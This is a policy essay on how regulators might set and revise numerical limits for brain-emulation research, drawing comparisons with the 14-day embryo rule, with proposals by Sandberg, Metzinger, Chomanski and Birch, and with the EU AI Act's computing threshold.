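She is right about the years before 2016, as Greely and the Nuffield Council both confirm, but later evidence suggests that the rule did constrain research. In 2016, two teams ended experiments that they might have continued, though one had no legal duty to stop. Over the next ten years, labs published work on monkey embryos well past day 14 but none on human embryos past that day. Scientists' complaints that the rule blocks important research are also evidence that it constrains them. How much the rule has held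 back science is unclear, because nobody knows how long human embryos would have survived or what studying them would have revealed.

Her suspicion that the limit will be relaxed once it starts to restrict research fits the history of the society's guidelines. The society kept the ban while it restricted no research, then dropped it five years after the first labs reached day 14. British law does not yet fit the pattern, because a scientist who grows an embryo to day 15 still commits a crime.

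## Possible gates for brain emulation compared

The 14-day limit on embryo research works because every embryo starts as a single cell and passes through the same stages at nearly the same pace. An inspector who knows that an embryo is 13 days old also knows that it has no nerve cells. An emulation of an adult brain would have all its capacities from the start, because researchers scan a brain that has finished growing. If faithful copies can feel at all, an emulated mouse could feel pain in its first simulated second, long before it reached a 14-day limit.

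### Time on the clock and time for the model

Software also separates the time on the laboratory clock from the time that passes for the model. If the model is a subject, the amount of experience a project creates depends on three numbers:

simulated time = number of copies × time on the clock × speed compared with real time

In 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a simulation of a mouse's cortex that took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, GeekWire reports. At that speed, the model would simulate ten and a half hours of activity in 14 days. A fly model running at 100 times normal speed would simulate almost four years in the same period, although a living fruit fly lives only a couple of months. A thousand copies of a model, each running at normal speed for 13 days, would accumulate more than 35 years in total without any copy reaching day 14.

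A lab could also save a model on its first day and reload that version every 13 days, so that the model never got past its first fortnight. The philosopher Anders Sandberg points out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people can stop an emulation, delete it and restore it from a backup, which "confuses many ethical systems." *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also lists quick and exact copying among the most basic features of software. Pausing is the least troublesome of these operations, because British law already excludes frozen time from an embryo's 14 days and could treat a paused model the same way.

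A regulator could instead limit the total simulated time across all copies. That would cap any suffering but would not prevent it from starting. The cap might also allow many injuries, since ten thousand runs of a three-second injury add up to less than eight and a half hours. A limit on how many times a lab may simulate an injury would address that problem more directly.

The fitting stage is the part of an emulation project most like gestation. Capacities might appear gradually over the trial runs, but not at a standard pace, since one team may need 200 rounds and another 20,000.

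Age still matters for the animal being scanned. If researchers scan a zebrafish larva, the copy has whatever capacities the larva had when they killed it, and the lab will have a record of the larva's age. An age limit borrowed from animal law could therefore apply to the fish, but not to the running model.

### Treating the copy like the animal

The best-known proposal for emulated animals is the "principle of analogy" in Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the principle, under which people should presume that an emulation may have whatever mental properties the animal had, and act on that presumption. If it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, people should regard pinching the emulated tail as cruel too. The principle requires neither a date nor a theory of consciousness, though good evidence that emulations feel nothing could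 overturn the presumption.

An ethics committee could apply this principle quite easily. If asked to approve injuring an emulated mouse, it would consider whether it would approve the same injury to a living one. In a talk a year later, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggested that an experiment too painful for a real animal may be too painful for its emulation, and called for an ethics of virtual lab animals. He has also proposed giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems. A modeller can confirm that every injury-sensing neuron is silent, which no vet can do for a living mouse. The model would then be useless for studying pain and would no longer be a complete copy, but a team studying how mice navigate a maze might lose very little.

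The principle also copies the gaps in the rules for living animals. Where labs need no licence to injure a living fly, they would need none to injure an emulated one. As Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability*, the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species that labs use most. An American lab that applied the principle using only this Act would therefore give emulated mice no protection.

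Copying also makes it hard to count the animals used in an experiment. Committees that approve animal experiments ask labs to use as few animals as they can. If a lab restarts one emulated mouse from the same saved state 10,000 times, it is unclear whether it has used one mouse or 10,000. The better answer seems to be 10,000, because if the emulated mouse feels pain, it feels it in every run. Deleting the memory afterwards does not undo the pain, just as a patient who forgets an operation may still have suffered during it.

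The analogy also requires an original animal to compare the model with. It works well for a neuron-by-neuron copy of a particular mouse, but some models combine data from many animals and fill in the wiring by statistical rules. No living animal corresponds to such a model, so a committee would have to decide how closely it resembles a mouse before applying the analogy.

According to Live Science, Sandberg thinks that reasoning alone will not settle whether software can suffer, and that researchers may have to build a human emulation and ask it. Asking it probably would not settle the question either, since a faithful copy would give the same answer whether or not it could suffer.

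### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger calls for a much stricter gate, a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the world without very good reasons. The risk is impossible to calculate at present, but it could be enormous and irreversible, since conscious machines might one day outnumber people. He wants scientists to use the time to find out what consciousness and suffering are. The ban could end before 2050 if they learn enough, or continue past it if they don't.

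The end date is clear, but the scope of the ban depends on what researchers intend and know. A team convinced that software cannot feel could run a whole mouse brain and deny that it had knowingly risked anything, so the ban would most restrict the researchers who take Metzinger's argument seriously. That would give teams an incentive to dismiss the risk. A published list of forbidden projects would remove this problem, but someone would have to decide what to put on it.

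Metzinger offers some help with that by naming four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
3. It can be in states that it wants to end.
4. It experiences those states as simply real and cannot step back from them. He compares this to looking through a window without ever seeing the glass.

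Metzinger claims only that a system lacking any one of the four conditions cannot suffer, not that the four together guarantee suffering. On this account, an engineer could build a conscious machine that never suffers by leaving out one of the conditions. He draws his red line at the second condition and says that nobody should deliberately create artificial selves, "however rudimentary".

This advice suits people who design AI systems from scratch better than people who copy brains, because a copy comes with whatever the animal had, including its model of itself. The phrase "however rudimentary" would also be hard to apply. Mineault describes a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as an internal compass, with activity moving round the ring as the fly turns. Metzinger grounds the simplest kind of self in the experience of being located in a body, at a place in space. A compass provides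 one small part of that. Hardly anyone would call the ring a self, but an inspector would need to know what else a fly model must contain before it counted as having one.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposal unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error. If the objection is that software is not the kind of thing that can suffer, it is unlikely to persuade Metzinger, whose argument requires only that we be uncertain whether software can suffer.

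He himself raises a more troubling objection, that the research scientists need to understand suffering may be what first produces it in a machine. McKeown makes a similar point about organoids. A ban wide enough to be safe might therefore prevent anyone from learning when to lift it.

A worldwide ban also needs worldwide support. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. He reports that the group removed the risk of artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought such topics would hurt their marketing. Others in the group might give a different account, but his suggests that a global agreement would be hard to reach.

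### Who would enforce a gate

Chomanski is less concerned with where the limit should fall than with who would protect an emulation from the people who control its computer, since they can alter, copy or erase it whenever they like. He considers licences, monitoring and ethics review boards, but doubts that officials would be any more reliable than scientists. As evidence, he cites studies in which child protection investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing, and notes that there is no agreed way to tell whether review boards protect research subjects.

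Chomanski prefers to protect emulations through competition. Human emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose between countries that wanted their taxes. An agency that neglected its clients would lose them. Chomanski admits that this will probably not work for animal emulations, which cannot sign contracts or complain about poor protection. For them, he suggests letting outsiders sue labs and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abused emulations, and perhaps give them a reason to hope for abuse, so he adds that insurers might help limit such suits.

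Lawsuits by outsiders would work much better with a fixed limit than with a sentience threshold. To prove that a model had suffered, a claimant would have to win the whole dispute about consciousness in court. If the law instead limited simulated injuries, the claimant could prove a violation from the lab's logs alone.

Outsiders would still have to discover the project. Chomanski suggests that agencies might find secret labs by monitoring energy use, which could work for a supercomputer but probably not for smaller machines. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a whole mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory. The leading graphics chips of 2025 held up to 288 gigabytes each, so four to seven of them could store the model, although moving signals between the chips might slow it down. A single server can hold that many chips, and a lab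 running one would have an electricity bill like that of any other company running AI software.

More recent work has added little specific to emulation. Birch's licences and codes of practice would cover emulations of animals that are sentience candidates, but he attaches no numbers to them. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left ethics and consciousness out of their 2025 survey. After the fly demonstrations of September 2026, Webb asked people to show the connectome some respect and gratitude, but thought it would be absurd to stop.

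Nobody appears to have proposed a numerical gate for brain emulation. The comparison below is therefore original analysis, and it uses invented limits to show how such gates would behave.

### Seven things an inspector could check

| Variable | What an inspector would check | How a lab could evade it | Theories that make it relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species scanned | Animal records and the source of the wiring map | Mix data from several species, or replace the map with statistical wiring | Workspace, higher-order and midbrain theories, where species differ in the structures they require |
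| Neuron count | The number of units in the model's files | Split the model into two projects, or let one unit stand for many neurons | None directly |
| Biological detail | Which features come from measurements and which the modellers made up | Leave out details that don't affect the result | Functionalism, where a detail changes the pattern of causes |
| Total running time | Computer logs, added up over all copies | Run copies under other names, or misreport the speed | None for whether the model feels, all for how much |
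| Connection to a body | Whether the model's output changes its next input | Replace the body with a simple program that returns sensory signals | Midbrain theories, and views that tie feeling to a body |
| Pain or reward circuits | Whether the relevant neurons are present and active | Remove the labels, or train other neurons to do the same job | Midbrain theories and most accounts of suffering |
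| Match to the animal's behaviour | Results of standard tests | Skip the tests, or weaken the output on purpose | Birch's framework and, in part, functionalism |

Integrated information theory and the biological view are missing from the last column because they would allow any model on ordinary servers.

Neuron count is the easiest gate to check but the least related to feeling. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation on a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain. Like the Digital Twin Brain, it gets its wiring from brain scans that cannot show individual connections. To save memory, the program recomputes many of the synapses by formula when a signal arrives instead of storing them all, so an inspector might find no file containing the complete wiring map. Any limit on neuron count that allowed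 this simulation would also allow every existing animal model. A lower limit could delay the work on brain disorders that its builders have in mind, even though the system doesn't copy any particular person's brain.

Biological detail consists of several variables. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons, the variety of cell types, the ability to learn, the detail of each neuron, the chemical signals and the timing. The wiring scale runs from invented connections to a complete map that people have verified. No existing model scores well on all seven scales, and the field has no standard tests. To add up the scores, a regulator would have to decide how much weight to give accurate wiring compared with, say, realistic chemistry. Neuroscientists do not yet know which details a faithful emulation needs, let alone which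 ones matter for feeling.

A gate based on behaviour would give labs a reason to make their models look less lifelike. Labs normally want their models to look as lifelike as possible, and some of the fly demonstrations relied on training to achieve that. If a lifelike model needed a licence, a lab might leave its model without a body and publish only graphs of its activity.

A test for a body has a similar weakness. A few lines of code could stimulate an emulated mouse's injury-sensing neurons whenever it makes the wrong choice, so the mouse can receive signals that depend on its actions without having a realistic simulated body. The inspector should therefore look for a loop from the emulation's output back to its input, whatever the lab calls it.

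### A worm, a fly and part of a mouse

Three models show how much the choice of variable matters. The worm model is hypothetical, since nobody has yet emulated a worm faithfully. It would copy the whole nervous system, in whatever detail proves necessary, and control a simulated body.

The fly model is the simplified one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, without a body.

The mouse model is the 2025 cortex simulation. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers helped build it. The team used pooled data on cell types and connections, so the wiring is that of a generic mouse. Each neuron is a branching tree with hundreds of compartments. But GeekWire reports that the model's connections cannot change with experience, and that it lacks very detailed sensory input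 and the effects of chemicals that adjust brain activity. The Allen Institute, which also worked on the model, shows it in a resting state.

| Variable | Complete worm | Fly brain | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species scanned | Roundworm | Fruit fly, one adult female | No single animal |
| Neuron count | About 300 | 139,255 | Almost 10 million |
| Share of the nervous system | All of it | All of the brain, without the nerve cord | About 14% of the brain |
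| Wiring | Measured | Measured | Generic |
| Detail of each neuron | As much as the copy needs | Very low | Very high |
| Total running time | Up to the lab | Up to the lab | Up to the lab, at 1/32 of normal speed |
| Connection to a body | Yes | No | No |
| Pain or reward circuits | Injury-sensing neurons, connected to movement | Some of the wiring, with most chemical signals missing | Cortical areas that respond to pain, with no deeper brain regions |
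| Match to behaviour | Close, if the model works | 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming | None to test |

The mouse simulation has the most neurons, about 70 times as many as the fly model and more than 30,000 times as many as the worm model, but it is the least complete. It includes only the outer part of the brain, while the fly model includes the brain but no nerve cord, and the worm model includes the whole nervous system. Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the mouse project, warned that a supercomputer can run a model that is neither complete nor accurate.

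A rule against models with more than a million neurons would stop the mouse cortex model, which has no body or behaviour and is not based on any particular mouse, but would allow the other two. A rule against models containing at least 90% of an animal's nervous system would stop the model of the worm, which has the weakest claim to sentience of the three species.

The fly's result under the second rule would depend on whether the rule counts only the brain or also the nerve cord. Shiu's model includes the whole brain, so it exceeds 90% if only the brain counts. If the nerve cord counts too, the share falls to about 84%, judging by the later map of a male fly. The rule's wording would therefore determine whether thousands of people could run the model at home.

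A regulator could use several variables together, but the results depend on how it combines them. Suppose it worries about models that are large, complete or connected to a body. A rule that stops projects with any one of these features would stop all three models, while a rule that stops only projects with all three features would stop none of them.

Species and completeness make a more sensible pair. The species indicates what the original animal could feel, and completeness indicates how much of that the copy might have. A rule could require a licence for any copy of at least 90% of the brain of a species on Birch's list of sentience candidates. The worm would not need one because its species is not on the list, and the mouse cortex would not because most of the brain is missing. The fly model would need one, which is probably too strict for such a crude model, but a licence is a much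 smaller burden than a ban. The regulator could also exempt models with no active pain circuits and no loop from output to input.

This rule still favors one side of a scientific dispute. Many neuroscientists think that pain depends on the cortex, and a team might one day copy the entire cortex of a real mouse, neuron by neuron. The copy would contain only about 14% of the animal's brain, so the rule would allow it. That is the correct result if midbrain theories are right, but if the cortex is enough by itself, the rule would miss a serious case. A regulator could avoid this risk by setting separate limits for the cortex and the deeper regions, though that would make the rule longer.

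The other proposals are also awkward to apply here. Under Sandberg's principle, a committee would treat the worm and fly models as it treats worms and flies, which in most countries means without restriction. The committee would have more trouble with the mouse simulation, because its closest living counterpart is an isolated cortex, not a mouse. Under Metzinger's ban, an inspector might look at the project's purpose. A University of Electro-Communications press release lists understanding consciousness among the simulation's possible uses. Studying consciousness is different from trying to create it, but if the ban covers anyone who knowingly risks creating it, an inspector could cite the press release as evidence that the project knew of the risk.

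### What each kind of gate would miss

The argument for a fixed limit is that everyone who applies it gets the same answer. A lab's logs show how many neurons it emulated, from which species and for how long. Someone certain that emulations are conscious and someone who finds the idea absurd can read the same logs and agree on whether the lab exceeded the limit.

A limit on neuron count may lie above the point where feeling starts. It leaves a much smaller margin for pain than the 14-day rule does. If flies can suffer, a limit of one million neurons would let labs run any number of fly emulations. Excluding flies would require a limit below 139,255 neurons, and excluding worms as well would require one below 300, which would rule out nearly all research on whole brains.

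The closest equivalent to an embryo without nerve cells is a connectome that nobody is running, which scientists can store and study for years. They can also simulate single circuits, such as the one that keeps a zebrafish's eyes steady, at little risk according to most theories of sentience. A rule against running a nearly complete emulation of a listed species' brain without permission would allow all of this work, but it would not protect a species that nobody thought to list.

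Supporters of a sentience threshold can reply that a fixed limit doesn't register the changes that matter most. A team could add a working pain circuit to a model safely under the limit while barely changing its neuron count. A sentience threshold could cover that change. It could also allow the 86-billion-neuron simulation in Shenzhen if experts agreed that nothing in it resembled a feeling brain. It would be harder to evade with tricks such as splitting a model in two, because inspectors would assess the whole system.

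But a sentience threshold has to be based on a theory, and the theories disagree far more widely than the proposed limits for embryos, which ran from about day 6 to day 35. For emulations on ordinary computers, a threshold based on integrated information theory or the biological view would permit everything, including a complete and faithful copy of a human brain. A regulator that accepted a very simple version of workspace theory, or Lau's view of what a small program could experience, might have to stop programs much smaller than the worm model, including some with no connection to neuroscience. Averaging the two positions would make no sense, because there is no system that both sides would recognise as halfway between "everything" and "almost nothing".

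Errors would also be easier to trace under a fixed limit than under a sentience threshold. If a neuron limit turned out to be too high, the regulator could work out which past projects had exceeded the right figure. If a threshold rested on the wrong theory of consciousness, nearly all its verdicts might be wrong together, and the records would show nothing unusual. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed limit for routine decisions, even though a threshold is aimed more directly at sentience. Theories of consciousness would still help regulators choose which species and circuits the limit covers.

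### Gates and free downloads

Regulators can license and inspect the clinics and laboratories where embryo research takes place, but brain models are increasingly run outside such places. Webb counted hundreds of demonstrations within weeks of the release of the male fly's connectome, including a simulated fly that runs on the user's computer desktop and another that plays a Super Mario game. A licensing rule for laboratories would not cover the people who made these demonstrations, and a rule that did would be nearly impossible to enforce.

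However, only a few institutions can make the maps. A complete mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars by the 2023 estimate, so its producers will depend on governments or large charities. A funder could set conditions before scanning began, such as restricting the full map to licensed groups or leaving the injury-sensing pathways out of the public version. Inspectors would then have to watch a few data centres instead of every home computer.

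Such conditions would weaken one of the field's strengths, its open data. Outsiders could show how little the fly demonstrations proved partly because anyone could examine the map and much of the code. A restricted mouse map would get less of that scrutiny, and students and poorer universities would lose access first. The control would also weaken as mapping became cheaper. It has to be in place before a map is released, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and the fruit fly map is already public.

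## Limits designed to be revised

A limit on brain emulation written in 2026 would rest on what neuroscientists know and what labs can run now, and both will change. The 14-day limit on embryo research has no procedure for revising it in response to such changes. When labs reached it, Parliament could only keep the limit or pass a new law. A regulator that started now could decide, before any lab reaches its limit, how that limit will change.

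### Five designs

One design puts the limit a set distance below the earliest plausible onset of sentience:

limit = earliest credible estimate − safety margin

Birch thinks policy on human fetuses should always follow the earliest estimate that has real evidence behind it, currently about 12 weeks of gestation. He does not add a safety margin, but a regulator could. With a four-week margin, research would have to stop at eight weeks, and if good new evidence lowered the estimate to ten weeks, the limit would move to six. At such a limit, scientists can truthfully say that the subject almost certainly feels nothing. The margin exists to make that true, but it also makes the limit look easy to relax, and a regulator that relaxes it one week at a time can remove the whole margin without ever deciding to do so.

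The law can also set a maximum while the regulator sets a lower limit for each project, as in the Nuffield Council's 30-day proposal. A team that reaches its own limit applies for more, and the regulator can agree without a new law. The regulator also learns from the early projects before any of them nears the maximum. But every team may start to ask for the maximum, and a regulator that has allowed it once may find it hard to refuse the next request.

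Britain's deeming clause treats the primitive streak as present after 14 days, even if a microscope shows otherwise. A rebuttable presumption works the same way until the lab produces good enough evidence against it. Restrictions start as soon as research reaches the limit, but harmless projects can be exempted without changing the number. This brings back some of the expert argument that a fixed number is meant to avoid, but only when a lab chooses to challenge the presumption.

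Limits based on a list, such as the animals in the 2022 Act, restrict research only on the listed species. If an expert body keeps the list, its speed matters a great deal, because a lab could finish a project on an unlisted species before the experts had read the evidence.

The last design gives the limit a date on which it either expires or comes up for review. If the limit expires unless someone renews it, labs that dislike it only have to delay. Under a review, it stays in force until someone changes it, so delay helps its supporters instead. A review is safer for preventing suffering, but an expiry date is better at getting politicians' attention.

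### The computing threshold in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has nothing to do with sentience. It is useful here because it applies a numerical limit to software and combines several of these designs. The number counts the operations used to train an AI model, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For language models, developers often estimate it like this:

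training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations with 15 trillion tokens, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ with 20 trillion.

Only the larger training run exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of serious harm that could spread widely. The model's developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

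According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it exists. An emulation lab could also make an estimate and give notice before running anything, since it knows which brain it plans to copy.

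The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage risk, not as proof that there is none. The obligations continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

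The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel. After six months the developer can request a reassessment, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons". The threshold therefore determines who has to produce evidence, but it doesn't settle a model's final classification.

According to the Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold is "initial" and should change with technology. The Commission can amend the threshold through a *delegated act*, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This is much quicker than passing a new law.

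So far, speed has made little difference. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

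In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes those amendments, still gives 10²⁵. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November the Commission's AI Office presented a survey of recent technical developments to an advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The number does not appear to have changed since.

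California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and has no procedure for rebutting it. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### Is computing power a poor proxy?

Critics object that the amount of computing used in training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three reasons: better efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning. More efficient training methods get more ability out of each operation. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one and gains many of its skills with relatively little computing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can improve it a great deal after the main training run.

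The European Commission accepts that computing is "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one available. It combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission thinks nobody could write the alternative, a list of abilities, precisely enough. The count also includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold just by moving work out of the main training run.

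The guidelines use a much lower number, 10²³, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations would count by that number alone, but the Commission says it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The Commission can correct the proxy's errors whether a model is wrongly included or wrongly left out, which is a good answer to the objection that the proxy is inaccurate. But it can only correct errors it notices, and a developer whose dangerous model falls below the notification threshold has no duty to notify it.

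Critics who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about which way to move it. One reason to lower it is that training is becoming more efficient, so models need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. But computing is also getting cheaper, and raising the threshold would keep it from catching more and more ordinary models. The right direction depends on whether the threshold is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability or only the most advanced models of the day.

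The European Commission treats the most advanced AI models as posing systemic risk, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this set of models may change as the technology improves and society adapts to it. A limit meant to prevent suffering in brain emulations should change with evidence about what they can feel, regardless of the size of the largest current model. If an emulated fly can feel pain in 2027, it will still feel pain in 2035, even if labs are running emulated mice by then.

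### Running ahead of the technology

Birch's *run-ahead principle* is that rules on sentient AI should always be stricter than present technology would justify, because they should also take account of credible future developments. Under this principle, a regulator would settle the rules for mouse emulations while labs were still working on fly emulations.

Birch gives two reasons. A breakthrough could come without warning, as the atomic bomb did for everyone outside the Manhattan Project, and leave no time to discuss what rules should apply. Large-scale suffering is also easier to prevent than to stop. He asks readers to imagine having the power to halt the breeding of very fast-growing chickens in the 1950s. A ban would be much harder today because an industry depends on those birds.

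The principle leaves open how strict the rules should be, and predictions of what is credible can be badly wrong. After a 2014 magazine article described a robot controlled by an early worm model, Birch thought that an emulation of the worm's behaviour might soon follow, but none has. Still, a limit set too early does little harm until somebody can reach it, though the history of the embryo limit suggests that pressure to relax it will begin then.

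### Who should decide

To revise a limit, a regulator has to know whether the evidence about sentience has changed and whether the benefits of the restrictions still outweigh the drawbacks. Birch would give the first question to experts, who would judge whether a being is a sentience candidate, and the second to a panel of randomly chosen citizens, who would decide which precautions are proportionate.

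Birch wants citizens involved because experts who weigh one harm against another are using their own values. His example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientific advisers recommended that Britain close its schools, in effect judging that protecting intensive care wards mattered more than the harm to children. He does not say they were wrong, but he thinks the public should have had more say in that judgement. In his view, adding professional ethicists would not solve the problem, because they have no special authority over other people's values either.

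Elected politicians could decide instead, but voters rarely choose a party for its policy on invertebrates, and neither animals nor software can vote. A referendum would give a clear answer once, but the limit may need review whenever a good study appears, and millions of people would have to learn the science each time.

Birch suggests panels of at least 150 people, who would hear the experts together and then discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25. The organisers would publish the options beforehand, and outsiders could force them to add more. A panel could invite extra members to speak for animals or AI systems. Parliament could still reject the panel's recommendations.

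The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that such panels ask everyone else to defer to conclusions they had no part in reaching. If a panel heard the arguments and recommended compulsory veganism, she argues, the public would not accept it, and she sees no reason why it should. Birch replies that people already agree they should take proportionate steps to avoid causing suffering, and his panels would only choose the steps. His reply seems right for a decision about how many injuries a lab may simulate, but it is less convincing for a complete ban on mouse emulation. Birch would consider a referendum if a panel's advice contradicted a government's central policies.

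### Moving too easily, or not at all

A limit can be moved whenever it blocks research. Birch worries that the embryo limit could move in small steps, each too minor to provoke much opposition, until it reaches a point the public would have rejected at the outset.

The Digital Omnibus shows how quickly inconvenient rules can be postponed. It delayed many of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Some delay was fair, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that supporters spoke of simplification and Europe's competitiveness, neither of which shows that the systems had become safer. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that the delay only gave the EU more time and left the underlying problems in place.

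The computing threshold shows the opposite danger, that a limit stays in place after the reason for it has weakened. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary", but it has no deadline for deciding whether an amendment is needed. By contrast, it must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year.

Writing down the grounds for revision in advance should help prevent labs from getting limits raised for competitive reasons. It should help less with limits that stay in place too long. If the rules state that only evidence about feeling can change a limit, a lab that wants a higher one has to discuss the animals or the model, and cannot simply point to a foreign competitor. A legislature can always repeal those grounds, but it would have to do so openly. Written grounds won't help remove an outdated limit without a deadline, because officials can agree on what would count as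 new evidence and then never look for it.

The grounds also have to state which way each result would move the limit. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a blog post on a more recent essay by Birch, discusses his worry that the same evidence can point in opposite directions for people who start from different reasonable beliefs. Suppose a crude fly model tends a simulated wound. A functionalist may become more confident that the model feels pain. Someone who is sure that software feels nothing may conclude that tending a wound requires no feeling, and so become less confident that real flies feel pain. According to the post, this can happen but probably won't be a major obstacle in practice, and people who handle evidence unreasonably are a bigger concern. Both problems are reasons to agree on the direction before anyone knows the result.

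Experts should be able to tighten a limit quickly, but loosening one should require more evidence, because a regulator can lift a mistaken restriction later but cannot undo pain. With only this rule, a limit would tend to get stricter after every false alarm, so quick restrictions should lapse after a set period unless somebody confirms them.

### A gate for a fly or a mouse

The following gate is an invented example, and all its numbers are illustrative.

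1. A lab needs a licence to run a model that copies at least half the neurons in the brain of a listed species, or half its cortex if it has one. A copy of half a brain probably feels nothing, so this leaves a margin.
2. The list starts with adult insects and adult vertebrates. Insect and fish larvae go on a watch list, and labs that copy them only have to notify the regulator. An expert body keeps both lists.
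3. No project may simulate more than 10,000 injuries a year, counted across all copies. Each licence sets a lower number.
4. The regulator presumes that a listed model can suffer. A lab can rebut this with evidence about the particular model, for example that its injury-sensing neurons are silent, but not with the general claim that software feels nothing. The regulator can also exempt a crude model by name, so that people who run it at home need no licence.
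5. A species or life stage joins the list for 12 months once two independent teams find one of a set of agreed signs in living animals. One sign is that injured animals choose a place where they have received a painkiller, while uninjured ones do not. To stay on the list, it needs a third study that supports the result.
6. Every three years the regulator reviews the whole gate, with advice from a citizens' panel. If it reaches no decision, the gate stays in force. Usefulness can justify a higher limit for one project, but not a higher maximum.

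In January, one lab has a licence to run an adult fly emulation and simulate up to 200 injuries. Another lab is emulating a fly larva, whose brain has about 3,000 neurons. Larvae are on the watch list, so this lab has notified the regulator, but it has no limit on the number of injuries it can simulate.

In March, a team reports that wounded larvae prefer a chamber where they received a painkiller. The expert body publishes a notice, but a single study is not enough to change the list. In June, a second team gets the same result, and larvae are added. The larva lab has to stop simulating injuries until it has a licence, but it can continue its other work.

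The lab tries to rebut the presumption in July. Its emulation leaves out the chemical signals the painkiller acts on, so the lab argues that the model cannot be in the state the experiments detected. The expert body rejects this because the missing chemistry might mean either that the model has no pain or that it has pain nothing can relieve. The lab then silences the model's injury-sensing neurons and goes back to studying how larvae crawl towards food, for which it needs no licence.

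In September, the adult fly lab asks for 400 injuries instead of 200 because its first results were unclear. The regulator can approve this because it considers usefulness when deciding on a single project. Another company wants the maximum raised to 50,000 because a competitor abroad has no limit. It has to wait for the three-year review.

In November, a citizens' panel considers what protection larvae should have while they are on the list. It recommends a cap of 50 injuries per project, rather than full licensing or notification alone. The experts' finding stands, but the precaution is lighter than the one for adult flies. If no third study supports the result by the following June, larvae will return to the watch list.

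Nothing would change for a mouse project over the same year, because adult mice were on the list from the beginning. A team that copied the entire cortex of one mouse would need a licence even though the copy left out most of the brain.

Under this gate, the larva lab could legally simulate as many injuries as it liked between March and June. If its model can suffer, a rule triggered by the first study would have prevented some of that suffering, but it would also have interrupted research after every result that later failed to hold up. A reasonable compromise might be to pause only the simulated injuries after one study, for up to six months.

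Evidence would hardly change one part of this gate. The experiments in March and June were on living larvae, and the gate applied their results to software by presumption. If the presumption is wrong, neither experiments on larvae nor the behaviour of a faithful copy will show it. The three-year review could still remove the presumption, but the regulator would then have to decide for itself which theory of consciousness to believe.
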